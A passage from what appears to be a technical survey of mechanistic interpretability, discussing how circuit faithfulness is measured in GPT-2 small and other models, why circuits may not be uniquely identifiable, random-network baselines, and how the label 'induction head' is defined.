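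Such scores are common. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured 1.17 for a Mary and John circuit found by ACDC and 1.49 for circuits found by Edge Pruning. Rai and colleagues used EAP on sentences with the names in the same order as in the running example, and the resulting circuit scored −0.12 on the same kind of sentence. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for a circuit that handles temporarily ambiguous sentences in a small Pythia model. The score is also unstable when the model barely outperforms its ablated version, because the denominator is close to zero.

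### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated in the same way. They then varied the method on the Mary and John circuit, using the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovered as the score:

- Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. With edges ablated separately at each position, which best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, the median was well above 100%.
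- Values from single three-name sentences gave lower scores than averages over many of them, at least when whole heads were ablated.
- Keeping the circuit's heads at every position or only at their own positions changed the score as well.
- Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and they rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether we average over sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%, while dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues scored sentences individually, some scored tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores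 spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore have an average score near 100% despite large errors in opposite directions on individual sentences.

The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. One of the tiny compiled transformers mentioned earlier calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". An edge from the input to its attention head carries nothing useful except each token's position. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt preserves it, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge can be left out. In the original test of ACDC, the search used values from other prompts, but the results were marked against the circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for the ablation in the search, ACDC and two other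 search methods recovered it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision whether to output a name should use zero ablation. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name sentences preserves that decision, so it tests only the choice between the names.

Recent work mostly confirms that the scores are sensitive to the choice of ablation. Zhang and colleagues retested the original 26 heads and measured a faithfulness of 0.956 with averages but only 0.644 with values from single three-name sentences. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found an exception using prompts whose examples add one to every sum, as in 1 + 1 = 3. Ablating a group of heads made the model return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, an average or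 a value chosen for each prompt. The choice of ablation probably matters less when an effect is that complete. Some studies now measure the variation directly, including *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which reports the effect of a fixed set of heads under removal and under patching in both directions.

### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

A faithfulness of 87% means little without a standard for comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied one by turning the criteria into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

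- Equivalence: on a random sentence, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to have the larger logit difference. In practice, each should win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- Independence: after the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's score on a sentence should reveal nothing about the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

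Two compiled circuits, which are correct by construction, passed all three tests. The Mary and John circuit failed all three. Among the circuits from trained models, an induction circuit from a toy transformer came closest to passing, failing only the equivalence test.

Failures of the equivalence test need careful interpretation because the test depends only on which score is larger, not on the size of the difference. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scored 3 too high on half the sentences and 3 too low on the rest would pass. The minimality result is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with the earlier finding that every head contributes, because Wang and colleagues could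 remove a head's substitutes before testing it, whereas Shi and colleagues tested each edge with its substitutes in place, which made redundant edges look unnecessary.

A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when researchers find no difference, but the test may have missed a real one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The Mary and John circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, presumably because even those usually lacked edges needed for the task. Ablating it also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. But when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. They therefore warn against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

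Comparisons with random circuits have since become more common, but they are often too easy to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. The Mary and John circuit beats far larger random circuits and still fails the three strict tests, so beating small ones proves little. The comparison also favours the circuit, because a search picked its edges for their effect on the task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* addresses this by repeating the entire selection procedure under the null hypothesis that the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable. It also notes that rejecting this hypothesis doesn't show that the selected set is minimal, unique or correctly described.

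### Whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name so rarely that its mistakes hardly affect an average over many sentences. Zhang and colleagues found 884 mistakes in 100,000 new sentences. They replaced the activations of everything outside the 26-head circuit with averages and checked whether the circuit still chose the same name as the full model. The two agreed on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuit chose the right name on the other 85% of the model's mistakes.

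Circuits from automated searches had the same problem. The ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits reproduced about 12% and 11% of the model's mistakes, and a much larger EAP-IG circuit, with 6,498 edges, reproduced 42%. All three searches were designed to match the model's whole output distribution, so the problem was not caused by rewarding circuits for right answers.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for heads that the 26-head circuit lacked. They added 63 units, each a head at a particular position, and tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 further sentences. The share of the model's mistakes that it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other sentences fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Comparable random additions raised the share of reproduced mistakes to at most 41.3%, and biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name raised it to 20.4%.

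Much of the missing influence came from the object being given. In one experiment, the added heads received information about "snack" in place of the actual object, such as "bone". This corrected 107 of the 137 mistakes that the additions had reproduced. The object seems to change what the S-inhibition heads read, and so which name the name movers copy. The algorithm of discarding the repeated name may describe how GPT-2 small usually succeeds, but it cannot explain these failures because it doesn't involve the object.

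A circuit may agree less with the model on the model's mistakes because many mistakes are close calls that a small disturbance could reverse, and not because the circuit is missing a mechanism. On difficult science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its wrong ones. But agreement was only 46.7% on right answers with equally narrow margins, so close calls could account for the whole gap. On the Mary and John task, a gap remained after margins were matched in the same way.

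### Testing the description

All the tests so far depend only on which components and connections are in the circuit. If someone swapped the labels "induction" and "S-inhibition" in the table, the circuit would still be 87% faithful. A circuit can therefore be faithful even if the account of what its heads do is wrong.

A plausible description can fail when tested. GPT-2 small got 42 of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 45 sentences about "the keys" wrong. They found a sparse autoencoder feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", that was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. This suggested that the cryptographic meaning of "keys" was disrupting the task. If so, removing the feature should have helped, but accuracy on these sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

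One way to test a description is to derive a new prediction from it. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. The result supports the general idea that the model detects duplicates, but it doesn't test what each head does.

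In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method that does. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph, in which each node computes something understandable (such as "the position of the first John") and corresponds to a part of the model. If the hypothesis is right, swapping a component's output for its output on another input should do no harm as long as both inputs give the node the same value. The test works as follows:

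1. Choose a sentence and start at the model's output.
2. For each component that matters according to the hypothesis, pick a random sentence that gives its node the same value, and use the component's output on that sentence.
3. Calculate that output by applying the same rule to the component's own inputs, and so on back to the tokens.
4. For components that don't matter according to the hypothesis, use their outputs on random sentences.
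5. Average the model's performance over many repetitions and compare it with normal performance.

The S-inhibition experiments come close to a single step of this test. The normal logit difference was 3.55. If the four heads carry only a position, replacing their outputs with those from sentences that have other names in the same positions should leave this figure unchanged, but it fell to 2.45. To test whether the heads carry only a name, a researcher would keep the name and let the position vary. Half the replacements would have the original position and half the reversed one, which gave −0.99, so the average would be about (3.55 − 0.99) / 2 = 1.28. The position hypothesis therefore preserves 69% of the behaviour and the name hypothesis 36%. Ordinary faithfulness could not distinguish the two hypotheses because both concern the same four heads.

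Causal scrubbing has two main limitations. Every path through the model needs its own set of replacements, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test is often impractical, according to Miller and colleagues. The test also checks only whether the hypothesis groups inputs correctly, and Redwood Research acknowledges that this cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis. Suppose a component computes 1/x but the hypothesis is that it holds x. Two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so the swaps change nothing and the wrong description gets a perfect score.

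### Comparing internal states

Two later projects tried to make such tests more rigorous. Geiger (2025) unifies causal scrubbing, path patching and circuit analysis in one mathematical theory, causal abstraction, in which faithfulness is a matter of degree. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) object that the usual tests in this tradition compare outputs without directly comparing the intermediate steps. They published the final version of their alternative in 2025.

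Their method splits the model and its description into the same number of steps. A function α translates the model's activations into the terms of the description, and a function γ translates back. Writing tᵢ for the model's state after step i and hᵢ for the description's version of that step, two of their conditions are:

- Equivalence: α(tᵢ) = hᵢ(α(tᵢ₋₁)). Starting from the model's previous state, the description should predict its next one.
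- Replaceability: replacing tᵢ with γ(hᵢ(α(tᵢ₋₁))) should leave the model's final answer unchanged.

Each condition may fail on at most a proportion ε of inputs. Two further conditions apply the same checks to all steps up to i together, because small errors can accumulate.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer they trained to solve logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₂", and the model must determine whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies them all. They concluded that the first layer parses the clauses and that, in the second layer, 34 neurons respond to particular assignments that would satisfy them. The model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

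There are two descriptions of what the neurons do. In the simple one, a neuron becomes active if any assignment on its list works. The other uses decision trees, which also allow a successful assignment to make a neuron *less* active. The table shows upper estimates of how often each description was wrong.

| Description | Changes the model's answer | Mispredicts the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 0.3% | 30.9% |
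| Decision trees | 1.3% | 18.2% |

A researcher who looked only at answers would choose the simple version, although it is much worse at predicting what happens inside the model.

The result still depends on choices about translation. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a well-known account of a small model that adds numbers modulo 113. The account matched perfectly when they treated two internal values as equal if both had the same effect later on. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step did not match at all. The conditions can distinguish x from 1/x only if the researcher limits the translation functions α and γ to simple ones, because otherwise the translation can do the missing calculation itself.

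Redundancy also makes this method harder to use on the Mary and John circuit. If two components carry the same information, replacing one with a wrong description may do no harm because the other still works. Palumbo and colleagues propose replacing several components at once, but they have no efficient way to run that test. Haklay and colleagues found that several heads labelled as "value fetchers" in a published circuit of 64 heads did not consistently behave as described.

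## Whether the evidence singles out one circuit

More than one circuit may pass the same tests, even strict ones. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited evidence would fit only one value. By analogy, a circuit is identifiable if only one candidate meets the researchers' chosen criteria. Faithfulness doesn't identify a circuit in the toy model where either head A or head B is enough to produce the answer, because A alone, B alone and the pair all score perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied.

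Three different problems can leave researchers unsure of a circuit:

- Several subgraphs of one model may each reproduce the behaviour.
- Several descriptions may fit the parts of one subgraph.
- The search may return a different subgraph, or the analysis a different description, when the prompts or settings change.

More data can steady an unstable estimate, but A and B would remain tied after any number of prompts.

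### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the correct output.

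They described each circuit by assigning its neurons logic gates, such as AND or OR, and kept every assignment consistent with the neurons' activations. This left an average of 536 assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithms' intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

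In another of their XOR networks, one neuron fits two descriptions. The neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. To treat it as a gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, it counts as 1 only when both inputs are 0, and with a cut-off of −0.003, it counts as 1 unless both inputs are 1. Either choice gives a consistent account of the whole network.

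Other rival descriptions hardly differ from one another. Méloux and colleagues list 24 for one circuit, but these use only six sets of cut-offs for when each neuron counts as 0 or 1. The four descriptions that share a set disagree only about what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. The 85 circuits also include every subnetwork that works, so some may just be smaller ones with extra parts added. Both counts therefore overstate the number of serious rivals.

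Even so, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of gate descriptions per network from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that classifies handwritten 0s and 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. But none of these networks is a transformer, and a circuit only had to give the right outputs to be counted.

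### Different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, a method that resembles Edge Pruning but sets every edge outside the circuit to zero. Each edge e has an adjustable number lₑ, and σ(lₑ), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the search favours keeping it. After finding one circuit R, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

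loss = fidelity + λₛ · sparsity + λ꜀ · completeness + λₒ · overlap

sparsity = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ) over all edges

overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ) over the edges in R

Keeping a new edge adds a penalty of up to λₛ/|E|, while keeping one from R adds up to (λₛ + λₒ)/|E|. If λₒ were four times λₛ, keeping one edge from R would be penalised as much as keeping five new ones. The search therefore avoids the first circuit's edges unless they are hard to replace.

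On the Mary and John task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time on sentences that the full model gets right. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges in either circuit, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other tasks, the paired circuits scored between 91% and 100%, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

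The overlap depends heavily on what the search rewards, as results for the Mary and John task show:

| Search | Overlap between circuits |
|---|---|
| DiscoGP with the overlap penalty | 4.1% |
| DiscoGP with different random starts | 18.5% |
| Edge Pruning, rewarded for the right name | 6.4% (lowest pair) |
| Edge Pruning, rewarded for matching all the model's predictions | 34.0% (lowest pair) |

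Requiring a circuit to match the model's whole output, not only its choice between two names, rules out many of the alternatives. The unit of analysis matters too. The two DiscoGP circuits overlap by 64% when compared by component, but each uses about 70% of all components, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that rival circuits should be common, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments. They assume that the effects of a circuit's parts on the output add up. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, two circuits must produce nearly the same output, and under further conditions those two will share few parts. However, they treat GPT-2 small as having only 156 parts to keep or drop, which allows fewer than 10⁴⁷ circuits. If each logit could take a thousand distinguishable values, this would guarantee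 a match on at most 15 logits, far fewer than a test on hundreds of sentences involves.

### How much a circuit changes with the data and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the circuits found by EAP-IG are when the data changes. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, allowing repeats, and ran EAP-IG on each. They also ran it on newly generated sentences and on paraphrases. On average across the models and tasks tested, two circuits overlapped by 56% after resampling, 79% with new sentences and 80% with paraphrases.

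The averages hide large differences. In the table, "error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Model and task | Overlap, resampled | Error | Overlap, new sentences | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 67% | 11% | 88% | 3% |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 100% | 8% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Mary and John | 39% | 66% | 86% | 15% |
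| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 66% | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 33% | 21% | 51% | 18% |

Resampling old sentences changed the circuits more than generating new ones did, though the two should have about the same effect. The errors were also much higher in some cases, so the two experiments probably started from datasets that differed in size or difficulty. Several of the Llama circuits rarely match the model's output, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work.

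Part of the variation comes from differences between sentences. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across sentences of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of this variation may be real, since an edge may matter more in some sentences than in others. Averaging over many sentences also reduces its effect on the estimated mean. With 100 sentences and a standard deviation equal to the mean, the standard error is only 10% of the mean.

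After scoring the edges, a search has to keep or discard each one, which can turn small differences in score into large differences between circuits. Suppose a search keeps 20 edges, and the edges ranked 16th to 25th have almost equal scores. Two runs could agree on the top 15 and choose entirely different edges for the last five places. They would share 15 of the 25 edges chosen by either run, an overlap of 60%, even though they agreed on the most important edges.

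Changing the search settings had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two greater-than circuits, of 10 and 28 edges, shared three edges, an overlap of 8.6%. The searches differed in whether they used the sum or the median of an edge's scores, and corrupted or average replacement values. Two Mary and John circuits, of nine and six edges, shared only one edge, but each disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

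The results were less chaotic for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings together and obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and four edges appeared in more than 80% of them. The circuits differed a great deal, but only within a small part of the model. The researchers point out that this kind of instability doesn't prove that a model contains several circuits, because noise in the estimates could also produce it.

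### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The neuroscientists had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, about 50 of every 1,000 tests will come out positive by chance, even with no real effect.

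Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that interpretability methods can similarly return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They gave film reviews to an untrained BERT model. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could predict this better than chance.

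A correction for multiple tests removes the spurious correlations. The probe's success is a harder problem because the information it uses is real. The input contains words such as "awful", and enough information about them survives random layers for a probe to find it. A probe that does better than guessing therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that training taught the network to compute anything.

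The proposed remedy is to test a finding against an explicit alternative. A researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and computes:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies performs as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which would usually not count as significant.

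In a test with 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the same probe on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. Probes on the last layers of Pythia-160M also passed this kind of comparison. They predicted the coordinates of places better than probes on versions with randomised layers, by a small but statistically significant margin.

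Fully random weights are only one possible comparison. Randomising a single block tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned, and shuffling the labels tests whether the method would find a pattern in any data. Each comparison rules out a different explanation, so researchers need to choose one that suits their claim.

The evidence from random networks is less direct for circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports several explanations even for untrained networks, but those networks happened to compute a logic gate. They therefore did contain a mechanism for the gate, and finding one is not a false alarm. A closer parallel to the dead salmon study is the mask-learning method that had some success on networks with reset weights.

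### From many circuits to no true claims

One might conclude from these results that no circuit claim is true. The argument would need four premises:

1. For a typical behaviour, several different circuits pass the accepted tests.
2. These circuits are rivals, so at most one can be right.
3. No further evidence could favour one over the others.
4. A claim is false if the evidence doesn't favour it over its rivals.

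Chen and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion. They consider the circuits they found meaningful and causally relevant, but deny that any one of them is the unique mechanism.

A claim can lack support and still be true. If two suspects fit the evidence equally well, a detective can't say which is guilty, but one of them may be. This objection doesn't rule out the weaker conclusion that nobody is justified in calling any one of the circuits the mechanism. That conclusion would still undermine much of the literature, so the other premises matter.

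Two circuits conflict only if each is claimed to be the only one. If each is enough to produce the answer, that redundancy is itself a finding about the model, and further experiments can reveal it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which components A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either copy is 1. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1, the model outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit containing both fits every result. Adding experiments can never enlarge the set of circuits that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the candidates.

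It is less clear that GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy on the Mary and John task. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backups that respond to damage. But when they removed the 1,158-edge circuit, 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges remained, and the model chose the right name only 46% of the time. The second circuit could not perform the task after this removal, either because it needed the 96 shared edges or because the rest of the model interfered.

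A search can also build a circuit that the model doesn't normally use. Chen and colleagues found one with just three edges that gives the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the token encodings to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. In the intact model, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which attends to the correct name, "Mary", and lowers its logit. In the three-edge circuit, the head's queries and keys receive no information about the sentence, so it must attend to every position equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" gets twice as much attention. If the head still lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, it lowers John's more than Mary's, which would explain the circuit's success.

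Ablations in the full model only partly fit this reading. Cutting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so the model doesn't depend on this chain. Cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, which is hard to explain, since cutting one edge should already break the chain.

Some claims hold for all the circuits found so far. Chen and colleagues ran their search 20 times with the overlap penalty, and 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20. The 11 edges alone chose the right name more than 90% of the time. When they banned the three edges of the smallest circuit, the search could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. The search did find good circuits when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks, but with a fixed order a circuit might succeed by always giving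 the first name, or always the second. These results are some evidence that every circuit for the mixed task needs at least one of the three edges, although a failed search can't prove it.

Claims about the effect of a particular intervention avoid this problem. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, the effect of patching a component has exactly one value once the model, the prompts and the replacement are specified. The evidence may still not settle whether the behaviour is located in that component. For example, Wang and colleagues found that reversing the position signal in the S-inhibition heads makes GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name on average. This finding holds however many other subgraphs can produce the right name.

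## Naming heads and circuits

A label such as "S-inhibition head" is easier to remember than the experiments behind it, and people soon apply it to other prompts and other models. How safely they can do so depends on the kind of property the label describes. There are four common kinds:

- Where the head attends: a previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one.
- What it writes: a copying head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to.
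- Its role in one task: an S-inhibition head steers other heads away from a repeated name, so the label has no clear meaning for text without one.
- How it is built: on one definition, an induction head must work through a particular link to a head in an earlier layer.

Evidence for one of these properties rarely establishes another. "Induction head", probably the best-known label in the field, has referred to each of the four at different times.

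### The first induction heads

Elhage and colleagues coined the term in 2021 for heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. These heads continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose that the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and that the text has just reached a second "D". Two heads then work together to predict "urs":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token across. The position of the first "urs" now holds a record that "D" came before it.
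2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "D", and looks for positions with a matching record. It therefore attends to the first "urs".
3. The induction head's OV half copies "urs" to the output and raises its logit.

The earlier head changes the later head's keys, a link that Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. If the previous-token head attended only to the preceding token, this link would give position j the following score, seen from position i:

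score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ₋₁

Here x is a token's encoding and W combines the weights of both heads. The score is high when the token *before* position j matches the current token. The token at j does not affect the score, but it determines what the head copies.

Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the model's weights. If the account is right, both W and the OV table should tend to match each token with itself, and so have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were extreme in both respects. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, so a strong link alone would have proved little, but selecting heads this way did not guarantee that the link would be positive. They also warn that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, since a matrix that has them can still lower the logits of some input tokens.

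They describe the two-head arrangement as the minimal way to make an induction head. Some other two-layer models also use a head that looks further back than one token, presumably to match longer sequences. GPT-2 seems to use a different mechanism. An earlier head attends from the second "D" to the first and copies its *position*, say 12. The induction head then shifts its query forward by one and attends to position 13, where "urs" is. Both mechanisms produce the same attention and the same prediction.

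### A definition by behaviour

A year later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wanted to find induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They admitted that the first paper had been vague about the definition, having given one name to a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. MLP layers also made it much harder to analyse the weights of larger models. They therefore defined an induction head by two scores on random tokens:

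- Prefix matching: they repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and average the attention that the head gives, from each token, to the tokens that followed its earlier copies.
- Copying: on 25 random tokens, they convert the head's output directly into logits and count only the increases. The score is 1 if the head raises only the token it attends to and −1 if it raises only others.

Random tokens prevent a head from scoring well just by relying on which words usually go together. The definition is less careful than the test. In several places it describes the head as attending to tokens that *preceded* the earlier copy, although the paper's examples make clear that the intended tokens are the ones that followed.

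Neither score measures how a head finds its target. Olsson and colleagues found that the scores agreed well with measurements of the weights in small models without MLPs, but they had no comparable check for large models. Writers often introduce induction heads as a two-head circuit, then add that they may account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt. Induction heads are defined by mechanism in the first statement and by behaviour in the second. A reader who combines the two will wrongly conclude that researchers have worked out the mechanism in large models. Reserving "induction circuit" for the two-head mechanism would help avoid this confusion.

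Even when a later head fits the description of an induction head, it may depend on other heads besides a previous-token head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used sequences in which the correct next token depends on a hidden context. It identified "context matching heads", whose outputs could be used to predict that context with over 85% accuracy. Setting the output of even one of these heads to zero could make a later induction head much worse at attending to the right token. Removing context matching heads also reduced the model's accuracy far more than removing the same number of other heads.

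### What random tokens leave out

The scores also say little about what a head does with ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues present three heads from their largest model that all count as induction heads:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When a text gives the same sentence in English, French and German, the translation head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word, even where the word order differs. The researchers tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the right positions in earlier lines of the same type. The head with the simplest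 task has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three, so the score alone wouldn't identify it as the most typical induction head.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that heads that copy repeated random tokens may follow a more general rule, which reduces to copying when the text repeats exactly. Repetition is the only regularity in such text, so copying may be the only useful thing a head can do there.

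In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that two name movers (9.6 and 9.9) and two of the heads they call induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) are all in the top 10% on both scores, so all four could count as induction heads by behaviour. But on the Mary and John prompt, the name movers write the answer, while heads 5.5 and 6.9 pass on a position that other heads use. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also show that an induction head can affect the output without promoting the token it attends to.

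### Different cut-offs under one name

Both scores vary continuously, so researchers have to choose a cut-off to list induction heads, although Olsson and colleagues saw a distinct group of heads with high values. In Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about 10 or 31 heads. Another study used a cut-off of 2%, which would give about 20 heads in this model. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) ranks heads by a copying score and takes the top 2% of each layer. This spreads the selection across the model, even if the strongest heads are concentrated in a few layers.

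These choices matter most when studies disagree about what happens after ablating "the induction heads". Two studies could ablate different heads of the same model under that name. A rule that labels the top 2% of heads as induction heads will also apply that label to some heads in any model, even one where no head performs induction.

### Token induction and concept induction

Copying one token at a time cannot easily explain translation, because a word may have three tokens in one language and two in another. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words. One of their examples is "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Their test works as follows:

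1. Write a random sequence followed by "waxwing", then repeat the random sequence. The model should now predict "w", and after it "ax".
2. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the repetition with other random tokens, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Run the corrupted prompt, but take one head's output at the last random token from the clean run.
4. Let the model continue past "w", and measure how much the patch raised the probability of "ax".

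The patch comes one position too early to affect "ax" in the ordinary way. If it makes "ax" more likely, the head was probably carrying more than the next token. For a concept c with second token c₂, the calculation is:

concept copying score = average over c of [P(c₂ with patch) − P(c₂ without patch)]

The token copying score uses random tokens instead of words and measures the probability of the next token. Feucht and colleagues calculated both scores for every head in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters. Few heads ranked near the top on both scores. Concept heads tended to attend to the end of a word, while token heads attended to the next token. As a control, they checked whether any head helped to predict the second token of a random sequence. The largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words, so the concept heads weren't just copying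 two tokens at once.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with their averages over ordinary documents. In Llama-2-7b, ablating concept heads reduced accuracy at translation and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect copying nonsense. Ablating token heads ruined nonsense copying and left the tasks that depend on meaning largely intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because it could use either kind of head to do so. With 32 token heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Llama-3-8b, with the same ablation, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line. The results from ablating token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

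The new label came from a new measurement and predicted which tasks performance would drop on. But a head can fit both labels. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b, for example, has the third-highest token copying score and also attends strongly to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

Researchers have also used "induction" in the names of other heads. Feucht and colleagues mention "semantic induction heads", which represent relations between words, and "symbolic induction heads", which work with abstract variables. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* named its "function induction" heads for their structural similarity to induction heads. They copy an operation, such as adding one, from the examples to a new sum. To test this role, the researchers added the heads' output to simple prompts that gave no reason to add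 one, such as "2=2" followed by "3=?". Each head contributed a different piece of the operation. The analogy with induction heads helped the researchers form their hypothesis, but a high prefix-matching score on random tokens would not have supported it.

### Which heads drive in-context learning

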